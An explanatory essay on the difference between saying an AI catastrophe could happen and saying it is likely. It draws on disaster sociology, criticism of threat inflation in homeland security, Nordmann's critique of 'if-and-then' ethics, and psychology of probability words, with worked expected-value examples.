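# Worst-case and possibilistic reasoning in arguments about AI catastrophe

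## What is the difference between "it could happen" and "it is likely"?

Possibilistic reasoning starts from what could happen and how bad it would be, and leaves the likelihood open or treats it as secondary. Probabilistic reasoning weighs each outcome by its likelihood. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) use both, and their gravest warnings concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A future in which people survived but permanently lost any say over what happened to them would also count.

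"AI could kill everyone," "there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100," and "we should act as if AI will kill everyone" need different kinds of support, though a speaker can move from one to the next within a paragraph. To support the first, a speaker only has to describe a coherent way for it to happen that nothing we know rules out. The second requires some reason for choosing 10 percent over 1 percent or 40 percent, and for choosing that date. The third is advice rather than a forecast, and whoever gives it has to show that the drawbacks of following it are acceptable even if the catastrophe never comes. Facts about AI are relevant to that advice but cannot settle it, since two people who agree on 10 percent may still disagree about what to do.

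### Clarke's case for thinking about possibilities

In disaster research, the contrast between thinking about what could happen and thinking about what is likely owes much to the sociologist Lee Clarke. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he surveyed catastrophes from toxic spills to asteroid strikes and argued that they are a normal part of social life, which societies should expect and prepare for. He complained that modern people equate probabilistic thinking with reason itself, and so regard anyone who worries about an improbable disaster as irrational. In his own summary of the book, Clarke says that worst-case thinking emphasises consequences over probabilities, for example by asking how many people might die if a chemical plant exploded, or what would follow if the power grid went down for six months.

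Clarke had finished the book, which includes a scenario in which New Orleans floods, before Hurricane Katrina struck the city in August 2005. Nine days after the storm, he applied the argument to the disaster in *Worst Case Katrina* (2005), an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Engineers had built the city's flood defences assuming that a storm above Category 3 was very unlikely. Carl Strock, the commander of the Army Corps of Engineers, said afterwards that the Corps had been 99.5 percent sure that all would be well, and that the other 0.5 percent had happened. Yet a year earlier, emergency officials had simulated a storm whose surge topped the levees and forced more than a million residents to leave.

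Katrina supports a more modest thesis than Clarke sometimes seems to want. He described the disaster as predictable and predicted. Forecasters had warned of an unusually active season, and a half-percent chance of losing a city was reason enough to act for anyone who took it seriously. On this reading, officials erred by treating a small probability as zero, and they could have done better by using probabilities properly.

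*Probability/Possibility* (2005), a blog post by idiolect prompted by a newspaper extract from the book, describes that rounding well. Planners tend to treat an event as one that will not occur if, on average, it should occur less than once in the period they care about. But there are many such events, and some of them will probably happen. Suppose a country faces a hundred independent disasters, each with a 1 percent chance of striking this year. The chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A planner who dismisses them all as unlikely will, more often than not, be unprepared for one that strikes. This argument, which is thoroughly probabilistic, makes good sense of a remark by the political scientist Scott Sagan that Clarke likes to quote, that things that have never happened before happen all the time.

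Much the same holds for two everyday examples that Clarke returns to. In *Disaster Could Have Been Far Worse* (Howard 2005), an interview with the Chronicle of Higher Education, he said that for passengers in a stricken plane at 30,000 feet "it's not the probabilities that matter, it's the possibilities". One could reply that the probabilities matter as much as ever but have changed, because a crash is very unlikely when someone boards a plane and much more likely once the plane has lost an engine. His other example, life insurance, comes up in an interview with his publisher, the University of Chicago Press. Few buyers expect to die today, yet we call people with dependants irresponsible if they go without cover. But a sensible buyer still looks at the premium, which the insurer sets by the odds. The examples show that "it probably won't happen" is a poor reason to stop thinking, but they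 leave open whether anyone can decide well without some idea of the odds.

Clarke's better argument concerns cases in which nobody knows the odds. In *Possibilistic Thinking*, published in *Social Research*, Clarke (2008) pointed out that large disasters do not supply a meaningful distribution of events that would approximate a normal curve. Actuaries can study millions of deaths, but researchers have only a handful of dissimilar cases of the largest catastrophes and none of human extinction. Clarke therefore proposed possibilistic thinking as a complement to probabilistic thinking, along with some conceptual tools to discipline it. According to the abstract, the approach highlights consequences without ignoring how likely they are.

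The second chapter of the 2005 book, on the perils of "probabilism", already made that qualification. It granted that we need probabilistic thinking and asked only that we not forget the possibilities. In his interview, Howard Clarke asked for "a balance" and conceded that balance has a downside. A possibilistic official would have evacuated New Orleans on the Thursday before the storm, and would have looked foolish if it had turned back towards Tampa. A reviewer in the London Review of Books' *short cuts* asked how many other priorities we should shelve to prepare for the worst. Clarke gives no general answer in these pieces, but he is suspicious of the people who usually give one. In the extract that idiolect quotes, he argues that governments and institutions have a vested interest in avoiding possibilistic thinking and offering the public reassuring probabilities instead.

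Critics of possibilistic thinking use the phrase for something less careful than what Clarke means by it. The sociologist Frank Furedi, in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, describes a cultural shift in which people come to believe that future dangers are unknowable and so stop trying to calculate them. John Mueller and Mark Stewart, in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, accuse American officials of probability neglect, which means focusing on how bad an attack would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. These critics agree with Clarke more than the shared vocabulary suggests, since they object to planners who neglect the odds and he objects to planners who consider the odds but forget the consequences.

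### What "possible" means

The word "could" covers several kinds of possibility. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, which is a very weak requirement. Physical possibility also requires consistency with the laws of nature. Philosophers often call this "nomological" possibility, and *Nomological possibility, chancy laws and zero-fit* defines something as nomologically possible if it is true in some world where the actual laws of nature hold. Those laws rule out a perpetual-motion machine, even though it is logically possible, but they do not obviously rule out a machine that designs a lethal virus.

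Something is epistemically possible for a person if what the person knows does not rule it out. We express this kind of possibility with "for all we know", and it varies between people and over time. Before Katrina made landfall, for all anyone knew, the storm would turn away from New Orleans. We now know that it didn't, so the turn is no longer epistemically possible, although it was consistent with the laws of nature. Something can also be epistemically possible even though it could not have been true. Someone who has never looked up the thousandth digit of pi can correctly say that, for all they know, it is a 7, even if it is another digit and could not have been otherwise.

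The less a person knows about how an AI system works, the more outcomes are epistemically possible for them, meaning they can't rule those outcomes out. "For all we know, AI will kill everyone" may therefore accurately describe the speaker's knowledge but convey little about AI. The claim is more informative if the speaker can describe a mechanism, identify which steps are physically possible, and point to evidence that would rule it out, but it still doesn't give a probability.

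### Probability and expected value

The number in "a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2100" is a subjective probability, which expresses a person's degree of belief. It cannot be an observed frequency, as a 10 percent chance of rain roughly can, because nobody has a record of past civilisations that built advanced AI and either survived or did not. The speaker is as confident of extinction as of drawing a red ball, blind, from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. Subjective probability is traditionally explained through betting, where believing something to degree 10 percent means regarding $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. That explanation suits extinction less well because nobody would be left to collect.

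A probability can be subjective without being arbitrary. Someone who assigns a 10 percent probability to extinction by 2100 must assign 90 percent to its not happening by then, and cannot consistently assign 15 percent to extinction by 2050. They should revise the figure when they get new evidence, and other people can ask how they arrived at it and how accurate their earlier forecasts were. None of this guarantees a good estimate, but it gives critics specific grounds for challenging it, which a bare "could" does not.

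P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Some people count only human extinction as catastrophe, while others include any permanent loss of human control, and deadlines range from a few years to none at all. The same p(doom) can therefore reflect very different views. For example, one person's 10 percent may refer to extinction by 2100 and another's to any AI catastrophe by 2030.

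A probability becomes useful for decisions when we combine it with the stakes. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. New Orleans provides a small sum. Suppose that Strock's half a percent was the right chance of a ruinous flood over the period that planners had in view, and take the $150 billion that Clarke reported, with a warning that all such estimates were guesses, for the property that Katrina destroyed. The expected loss is

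0.005 × $150 billion + 0.995 × $0 = $750 million.

Defences that removed the danger altogether would have been worth up to $750 million counting only property, and more if lives were counted too.

If the true chance is 2 percent, the expected loss rises to $3 billion, and a $1 billion levee that looked too expensive becomes well worth building. An engineer with a few decades of weather records may not be able to tell which of the two chances is correct. Whalen, Taylor and Cohen (2008) argue in *Possibilistic Risk and Counterfactual Probabilities* that expected-value calculations in risk assessment are generally very sensitive to uncertainty about rare events. They propose a separate measure of possibility for events whose probability we cannot reliably tell apart from zero, and illustrate it with the escape of hazardous material from a high-containment laboratory. Extinction is an extreme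 version of the same problem, because the loss is so large that a small disagreement about the probability can change whether a precaution is worth its cost.

### What follows from "it is possible"

People use the claim that a disaster is possible to conclude that it deserves study, that it is likely, or that we should act as if it were certain. Each conclusion needs a separate judgment.

The step from "possible" to "worth studying" is often sound. Research usually takes few resources compared with the harm in question, and it is how we find out whether a danger we can't exclude is real. But readers who commented on the idiolect post pointed out limits to this step. One wrote that resources are finite while the problems that might arise are not, so anyone setting priorities has to return to probabilities. Another thought possibilistic thinking very useful for broadening the mind, but not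 for choosing what to do. This seems about right. Logical possibility alone doesn't justify research funding, but a plausible mechanism and enormous stakes make a fairly strong case for it, even before anyone can quantify the danger.

Concluding that a disaster is likely because it is possible is an error of belief. A possible event may have one chance in a billion or be nearly certain, and dwelling on how terrible it would be doesn't narrow that range. The policy writer Oren Cass accuses "catastrophists" of this error in a passage about climate change quoted in *Don't Worry*, a post at aleph.se. He says they mistake an extreme forecast, which describes the far end of what could happen, for the expected one, and so come to treat catastrophe as something we know will happen. Clarke's officials made the opposite and equally illogical error when they went from "unlikely" to "it won't happen",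 which proved deadly in New Orleans.

Acting as if the disaster were certain is different again, because a person can do it without believing anything false. Someone can think the chance is 1 percent, say so openly, and still behave as though it were 100 percent. That is a choice of decision rule, and it needs its own defence. In the New Orleans calculation, expected value justified spending up to $750 million. A planner who acts as if the flood is certain may spend up to $150 billion, two hundred times as much, and has to explain the difference. Ordinary precautions, such as buying fire insurance, need no such explanation because they don't involve treating the disaster as certain.

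The security technologist Bruce Schneier regards worst-case thinking as indefensible. In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), he defines it as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, and he objects that it serves both sides of any dispute equally well. Opponents of a nuclear power plant can imagine a meltdown, and its supporters can imagine society falling apart without electricity. The objection applies fairly easily to AI, since someone can always imagine a plague that only a more capable AI would have stopped. It does not prove that every worst-case rule is mistaken. A defender might argue that some losses are different in kind, or that one of the two imagined disasters is far better supported than the other, but they would have to make that argument, because showing that a disaster is possible does not establish either claim.

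Arguments about AI extinction can therefore be judged by whether they state probabilities that other people can examine or move from "possible" to "probable" without support. If no reliable probability is available, we also have to ask whether the stakes justify planning for the worst anyway.

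## Why do critics of threat inflation distrust worst-case reasoning?

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Many of its critics write about war and terrorism. They distrust worst-case reasoning because it lets officials justify almost any expense by describing a disaster without saying how likely it is. The American political scientist John Mueller has made this case about Soviet communism and terrorism.

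### Mueller on the Cold War

Mueller (2005), in *Simplicity and Spook*, argued that since 1945 the United States had commonly exaggerated foreign threats and then overreacted to them. Lenin, Stalin and Khrushchev repeatedly announced the coming defeat of capitalism, and Mueller thought prudent Western governments had to take this hostility seriously. He objected to their further assumption that Moscow was strong enough to carry out the threat and willing to risk a world war over it.

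When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff believed the invasion was a Soviet feint to draw American forces away before a general attack on Europe. No attack came, and *The Dangers of Alarmism* (Mueller, 2015) cites historians who have found no serious plan for one in the Soviet archives. The American defence budget had quadrupled before they reported this. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans also became alarmed about the Soviet economy, and in 1960 the CIA calculated that Soviet output might be triple that of the United States by 2000. In the late 1970s a group called the Committee on the Present Danger warned of a vast growth in Soviet military power. Bernard Brodie, a leading nuclear strategist, wrote in 1978 that "worst case fantasies" lay behind such fears.

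Mueller is writing with hindsight. A war with a 10 percent chance of happening will fail to happen nine times out of ten, so the absence of a Soviet invasion does not prove that the danger was negligible. His criticism of how officials reasoned is harder to dismiss, because they made a mistake regardless of what happened later. In 1950 the facts also fitted a milder explanation, that the Communists were making a limited probe at a weak point, and Mueller finds no sign that anyone in authority considered it.

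Mueller found the same omission after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that every security expert had expected dozens more attacks on that scale. Intelligence sources told reporters in 2002 that between 2,000 and 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives were inside the country, yet by 2005 the FBI had found no true sleeper cells. Mueller and Stewart, in *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), called the early alarm understandable but thought the experts should still have considered that the attacks might have been an aberration. In Mueller's view, Cold War planners had inferred that the Soviet Union desperately wanted to do what it appeared able to do, while counterterrorism officials inferred that terrorists were able to carry out what they wanted to do.

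### Five forms of probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein seems to have coined the term "probability neglect". He argues that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people tend to neglect its probability and demand a large government response even if the risk does not warrant one. Psychologists have tested this claim in experiments. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in their conference paper *Terror, Security, and Money* (also the title of their book that year), applied the term to the methods of the US Department of Homeland Security. Officials using those methods can neglect probability even when they are calm.

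Mueller and Stewart describe five such practices, the most familiar of which is dwelling on the worst case. In response to the observation that international terrorism kills few people each year, Michael Chertoff, then secretary of homeland security, said in 2008 that weapons of mass destruction could kill far more. Mueller and Stewart reply in their book that he avoided saying how likely such an attack was, and that only a limited part of his budget concerned those weapons.

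Officials also added likelihood to consequences when they should have multiplied the two, as the worked example below shows. They ranked targets against each other without establishing how large any of the risks was. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami. Before paying for tsunami defences, the city would want to know how likely a tsunami is.

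The remaining two practices exaggerate the facts that go into the calculation. Nearly half of federal homeland security spending went to protecting "critical infrastructure" and "key resources". Officially, these were things whose loss would debilitate the country or that the economy and government needed for minimal operations. Mueller and Stewart respond that losing many of them would cause little more than inconvenience, and that the economy and government kept working well above a minimal level even after September 11.

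Officials also inflated the abilities of terrorists. In a long 2009 report on protecting infrastructure, the department spent two paragraphs on the "terrorist adversary", whom it described as relentless, patient and flexible. Mueller and Stewart compared this description with fifty cases since 2001 in which Islamist extremists had targeted, or appeared to target, the United States. The researchers who wrote up those cases mostly used words such as "incompetent" and "amateurish", and in almost half of the cases a police or FBI operative was inside the plot.

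"Probability neglect" describes all five charges only loosely. Someone who overrates the importance of a bridge has misjudged the loss, and could do so while stating the exact probability of an attack. Keeping the charges separate helps when judging other warnings. A person who warns about AI might exaggerate what the systems can do, exaggerate the harm, or leave out the likelihood, and each mistake has a different remedy.

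### Adding and multiplying

According to Mueller and Stewart, the department frequently scored a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack together on an 80-point scale, scored the likelihood of an attack on a 20-point scale, and added the two. Suppose that a dam scores 80 for vulnerability and consequences, because it is easy to destroy and many people live below it, but 0 for likelihood, because nobody will attack it. A railway station scores 40 and 20. Addition puts the dam first, by 80 points to 60. Multiplication reverses the order:

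dam: 80 × 0 = 0

station: 40 × 20 = 800

Multiplying the scores gives the sensible answer because, as in any expected-value calculation, a loss that will not happen counts for nothing. If the scores are added instead, a bad enough outcome takes priority however improbable it is. For example, a target that scores 80 for vulnerability and consequences outranks every target that scores below 60 on the same measures, regardless of how likely an attack on either is.

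It is less certain that the department ever used this exact scale. Mueller and Stewart take it from the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007), which describes a method that changed over time. In fiscal years 2004 and 2005 the department did add its scores, but they were for threat, critical infrastructure and population density. From 2006 it defined risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, and the weights of 20 and 80 percent date only from 2007. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also gives the formula as a product.

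Percentage weights are odd in a formula that multiplies its factors, because multiplying one factor by a constant rescales every target's score equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. This may be why Mueller and Stewart assumed that the factors were added. The dam and station examples show the problem with adding the factors, but they are weak evidence of what the department was doing by 2007.

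### Numbers in place of adjectives

Mueller and Stewart also searched the department's publications, extensively by their own account. They found no statement of how likely a terrorist attack was beyond words such as "high", "imminent", "persistent" and "emerging". "What is needed are numbers, not adjectives," they wrote in the book. They found plenty of predictions of what various attacks would cost, but only one published estimate of how much a measure would reduce risk, in a 2008 press release about rail security.

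The economist Kip Viscusi had warned that good numbers on terrorism do not exist, and that without them it is hard to say how much to spend on preventing it. Mueller and Stewart's answer is to turn the question round and work out how many attacks the spending would have to prevent in order to pay for itself. The benefit of a security measure is the probability of a successful attack, multiplied by the loss it would cause and by the share of the risk that the measure removes. Setting that benefit equal to the cost gives

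break-even number of attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed).

They put the yearly increase in security spending since 2001 at $75 billion and assumed, generously in their view, that it removed 45 percent of the risk. For an attack like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010, with a loss of $100 million, the answer is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or about 1,667 attacks a year. Larger attacks give smaller answers:

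| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Times Square car bomb | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | about 33 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | roughly one a year |
| Nuclear bomb in Manhattan | $5 trillion | one every 30 years |

The nuclear case shows that cost-benefit analysis does not automatically dismiss extreme events. One attack every 30 years is a yearly chance of about 3.3 percent, still higher than the one percent at which Dick Cheney, as vice president, wanted officials to treat a nuclear threat from al-Qaeda as real. But the required probability falls as the loss grows, and for human extinction it could be so low that nobody would know how to check whether the true chance exceeded it. Mueller and Stewart also point out that someone who fears a nuclear bomb in Manhattan should logically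 spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism rather than tens of billions a year on general protection.

Some critics use insurance premiums to show that terrorism risk can be estimated. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies an annual chance of less than 1 in 30,000 that an attack would destroy it. This figure probably makes their case look stronger than it is. Insurers left the market after September 11 and returned once the federal government agreed to share the largest losses, so the premium may not reflect the full risk of a catastrophic attack.

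### Schneier's objections and Furedi's cultural thesis

Mueller and Stewart quote the word "possibilistic" from Bruce Schneier in their 2011 paper and again in the first chapter of the book; neither of them introduced it into this debate. Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) gives four reasons to believe that worst-case thinking leads to bad decisions.

Bruce Schneier says that worst-case thinking considers what could go wrong with an action but ignores its benefits. It also begs the question by requiring anyone who proposes an action to prove that the nightmare is impossible, which nobody can do. And each side of a dispute can imagine its own catastrophe. In his example, a nuclear power plant could melt down if it is built, but society could collapse for lack of power if it isn't. Sunstein makes a similar complaint about the precautionary principle, the rule that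 we should act against a possible harm before we have proof of it. He says that, taken seriously, the principle forbids every course of action, including regulation.

Schneier's remaining objection is that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance" by directing attention to what we don't know and can only imagine. He cites Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary during the invasion of Iraq, who said that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is true if nobody has looked. But suppose that we start out thinking it equally likely that sleeper cells exist or don't, and that a search would find them 80 percent of the time if they did. If the search finds nothing, the probability that they exist falls from 50 percent to

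(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17 percent.

Each time a thorough search turns up nothing, an official should become less afraid. The FBI's director came close to the opposite reaction when he told Congress that he was very concerned about "what we are not seeing".

Schneier's own remedy is to require anyone proposing a change to justify it over the status quo. This is less neutral than it sounds, because opponents of a new technology can say that its developer is changing the world, while the developer can say that the opponents are changing the law.

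Furedi sees these habits as symptoms of the wider cultural shift towards seeing future dangers as unknowable. He argues that people once expected science to turn uncertainty into calculable risks, but now ask what can possibly go wrong, to which the answer can always be "everything". He adds that they often then treat what can go wrong as likely. He finds the same reasoning among political opponents. President Bush said that America could not wait for final proof that might come as a mushroom cloud, while Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that someone who smells smoke does not wait for the house to burn down.

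Furedi's longest example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. One Wall Street economist warned of famine in the United States, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Furedi regards the episode as a panic that treated a technical problem as an apocalypse. But some of that money paid for repairs, so the uneventful New Year could mean that the danger had always been small or that the repairs worked. Furedi does not compare organisations that fixed their systems with those that did not, which he would have needed to do to tell these explanations apart.

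Furedi's claim that worst-case reasoning has become more common is also open to doubt. He quotes recent politicians, campaigners and officials who reason this way, but the quotations don't show that people did so less in the past. If Mueller is right about the Joint Chiefs in 1950, American planners were reasoning from worst cases long before the culture he describes.

### What a missing number does not prove

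Officials who give no likelihood for an attack have failed to justify their spending, but the attack may still be likely. Mueller and Stewart offer separate evidence that terrorism is a small danger. They calculate that in the years after 2001 Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones, fewer than the 320 a year who drowned in bathtubs in the United States. They ask anyone who expects a sudden break with this record to explain why.

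People who warn of extinction from AI do expect such a break, so it is fair to ask them to explain why. But it would be unfair to count the historical record against them in the same way. Terrorists have had decades to show what they can do, but nobody has yet built an AI system capable of killing everyone, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence of how dangerous such a system would be.

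Mueller accepts that governments sometimes underestimate threats. Before the Second World War, he writes, Americans misjudged both Japan's military capacity and its willingness to take risks, and other governments misjudged Hitler. They misjudged Hitler partly because many people held the worst-case belief that the next war would annihilate humanity, and concluded that he could not be willing to start one. Michael Sheehan, a former counterterrorism chief in New York, thought that officials had underestimated al-Qaeda before September 11 and overestimated it afterwards. These cases show that officials err in both directions, but we cannot use them to determine which error people are making about a new danger.

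Stating a probability does not prevent exaggeration either. In 2004 Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America more likely than not within a decade. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year, which comes to 89 percent over ten years. Neither event happened. A decade without an explosion counts heavily against Garwin's estimate, which implied only an 11 percent chance of that outcome. A decade without an attack does not refute Allison, who left open a chance of almost half that nothing would happen. We can judge both forecasts against what happened because each man gave a probability.

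Officials can also make numbers look more reliable than they are. The National Research Council's reviewers, whom Mueller and Stewart quote with approval, concluded that most of the department's risk analyses outside natural disasters deserved only low confidence. They also complained that staff put too much effort into quantification and trusted highly uncertain figures. In 2016 the department commissioned a new national assessment, which RAND published as *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018).

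### Questions to put to a warning

In their book, Mueller and Stewart list questions they think officials should have answered before spending the money. These include what the likely consequences of an attack are, as opposed to the worst conceivable ones, what else the money could buy, and whether a 1 in 20 million chance of a terrorist incident on a flight is safe enough. Similar questions apply to a warning about any danger. Does the speaker say how likely a specific event is by a specific date? Has anyone weighed the proposed response against that likelihood?

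Allison answered the first three questions by predicting that a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not within ten years. The terrorism scholar Walter Laqueur was less precise in 1996, when he wrote that some terrorist groups would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction "in the foreseeable future". He gave an event and a likelihood, but his deadline was so open that he could always say the time had not yet come. Chertoff used a dreadful event to defend his whole budget without giving a likelihood or a date, or showing that the budget was a sensible response to that event. Someone who says only that AI could lead to catastrophe has not answered any of the four questions, though they may have answers when asked.

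## How does "could" turn into "will"?

A writer can lead readers from "could" to "will" without claiming that a disaster is certain. Usually the writer introduces a future technology with an "if" and then discusses its consequences as though that condition were known to be true. Readers can also make this shift on their own. They may take "could" to mean a higher probability than the writer intended, or find an outcome so frightening that its probability hardly affects what they want done about it.

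### Nordmann's "if and then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) found this pattern in ethical debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. An "if-and-then" statement begins with a technology that people might develop and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. The future looks possible in the first half of the statement and inevitable in the second. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening" the conditional. He objects to it partly because people have a limited capacity for ethical concern, and worrying about an imagined future leaves less of it for the technologies they already have.

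In one of his examples, he accepts that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts today that research will deliver immortality is already complicit in murder. That would oblige us to support the research however unlikely it is to succeed, and nobody has given a reason to think its chances are good.

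Some invented numbers show how much a forgotten "if" can matter. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will outperform people at nearly everything this century. If it does, there is a 20 percent chance that people lose control of it, and if they lose control, a 50 percent chance that it kills everyone. The chance of extinction by this route is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 percent.

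Even if the writer has misstated nothing, a reader who forgets the first "if" will come away with 10 percent, and one who also forgets the second will come away with 50 percent.

The condition "if present trends continue" is especially easy to forget. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and the minutes suggested that at "a similar rate of progress" they might match natural speech by 2020. But two measurements fit very different trends. If the speed rose by the same amount every year, it would reach about 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters by Nordmann's conversion. If it grew twentyfold every four years, it would reach 1.4 million bits a minute, far faster than anyone talks. The forecast depends on which trend is assumed,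 and the quoted passage does not explain that choice.

Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be submerged within a few decades" has the same grammar, but people responded by asking whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, and nobody began working out an ethics for life under water. Nordmann therefore cares about whether people go back and examine the "if".

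By that standard, many warnings about AI are easier to defend than the promises of immortality that Nordmann criticised. People who campaign to stop a dangerous machine from being built want the "if" to turn out false, so they can hardly treat the machine as inevitable. They may still exaggerate how likely it is to be built if nobody intervenes.

### Two passages about AI

Nordmann tested his critique on a passage by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk. The passage concerns the arrival of human-level AI, the first step in many extinction arguments. Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without such AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years.

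Nordmann accuses Bostrom of inferring that two outcomes are equally probable from the fact that neither is certain. This seems unfair. Bostrom did say that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, but two assumptions can both lack support without being equally likely, and he asks readers only to consider a possibility. Nordmann's stronger objection is that Bostrom takes an outcome seriously merely because we can't be sure it is impossible, a standard that too many outcomes would meet. Nordmann also called the prospect "incredible" in 2007, when that was easier to say than it is now.

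Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who draw on Nordmann in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI and existential risk, quote a passage that comes closer to dropping its conditional. In it, Saavedra-Rivano divides the impact of AI into a short term and a longer term, separated by "the moment when AI entities would acquire self-consciousness" and begin to reason from their own views of the world. Saavedra-Rivano then acknowledges that there is plenty of discussion about whether machines can be sentient and when that might happen.

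The acknowledgment makes this a mild case, but it comes too late to affect how the author divides the future. If machines never become conscious, the "longer term" never begins, and claims about it apply to nothing. The author could have avoided this by defining the longer term by date and treating machine consciousness as one possible development within it.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that the 81 papers contain many bold but unsubstantiated claims. However, they took their sample from two academic databases, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so we can learn little from their review about how often the best-known warnings turn "could" into "will". One warning they quote is hedged. In a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, wrote of nonhuman minds that "might eventually"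 outnumber and replace us.

Writers can speculate without sliding from "could" to "will." Armin Grunwald, responding to the debate that Nordmann helped to start, argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies as long as writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He would not call such work applied ethics. In an argument about AI, making this clear would mean saying which steps rest on evidence about existing systems and which on conjecture about systems nobody has built.

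### What people hear in "can" and "possible"

Writers who keep every "might" still can't control how readers interpret it. Psychologists have found that speakers and listeners use the same probability words differently. According to *A pragmatic view of verbal probabilities* (2013), people typically read "possible" as a chance of about 40 to 50 percent. But Juanchich and colleagues describe experiments in which people asked to complete a sentence about what is "possible" most often choose the highest or lowest outcome offered, which tends to be rare.

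Suppose a company tests 100 laptop batteries. Most last about three hours, and two last five. A salesperson who says the battery "can last five hours" is telling the truth about 2 percent of them, but a customer may think five hours is fairly common. Teigen and Filkuková's 2013 paper on this mismatch is titled *Can > Will: Predictions of What Can Happen Are Extreme, but Believed to Be Probable*.

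Speakers tend to use "will" for the lowest outcome in a range, as when they say that a battery will last two hours. Perhaps only 5 or 10 percent of batteries stop at two hours, but nearly all last at least that long. In ordinary speech, "can" often refers to the highest outcome instead, so a listener who treats the two words as weaker and stronger versions of the same forecast misunderstands both.

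The effect may be stronger for harms. In five experiments reported in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen told people what products such as cosmetics and drugs "can" or "will" do and asked them to estimate how often those effects occurred. Participants thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended benefits. Manufacturers have to report side effects, so a "can" on a medicine leaflet may refer to something very rare.

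"AI could kill everyone" follows the same pattern, because the speaker has named the most extreme outcome. A listener who takes this to mean a 40 percent chance attributes to the speaker a claim the speaker may not believe. The 40 percent figure may not apply here, though, because the experiments dealt with things like batteries and medicines, and someone who finds the idea of extinction absurd may infer a much lower number.

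### Imagining a scenario in detail

Describing how a disaster would unfold can also raise its judged probability. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published a theory of this effect, which they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description receives some amount of support from whatever evidence it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for its alternative, then

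judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting A into specific scenarios usually increases its total support, because each scenario reminds people of something they had overlooked. Suppose someone gives "AI kills everyone by 2100" a support of 1 and "it does not" a support of 9, so the judged probability of extinction is 10 percent. A speaker then describes an engineered virus, an accidental war and a collapse of the food supply, and the support for extinction rises to 2.5. The judged probability becomes 2.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 22 percent, although the listener has learned no new facts. If the speaker also described several ways things might go well, and this doubled the support for survival to 18, the probability would fall back to about 12 percent.

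The higher figure is sometimes the more accurate one, since a person may have overlooked a real danger until somebody mentioned it. But some of these judgments cannot be right. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, mentions a study in which people offered to pay more for flight insurance against "terrorism" than for flight insurance against all causes. The all-causes policy already covers terrorism, so it cannot be worth less.

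Experts are susceptible too. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' political forecasts, found that scenario exercises pushed experts' probabilities up until they added to more than 100 percent. Suppose a forecaster thinks hard about each of four futures, exactly one of which must happen, and gives them probabilities of 60, 30, 25 and 15 percent, which add to 130 percent. Dividing each figure by 1.3 brings the total back to 100 percent and lowers the last from 15 to about 11.5 percent, but this assumes the forecaster inflated all four in the same proportion.

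Checking that probabilities add up to 100 percent won't catch every inflated forecast. Someone who gives extinction 30 percent and survival 70 percent passes the check, even if the 30 came from years of imagining disasters. It may help to imagine other outcomes as well. Global Cognition, a website about thinking skills, describes research by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman on reducing the bias that comes from dwelling on one outcome, and recommends thinking about others that seem unlikely but possible. Tetlock's result suggests that forecasters who try this should check their totals afterwards.

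### When the outcome is frightening

In the cases so far, the listener overestimates the probability. People may also know the probability but give it little weight, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. He distinguishes this from judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind, though he admits that in practice it is often hard to tell which is happening.

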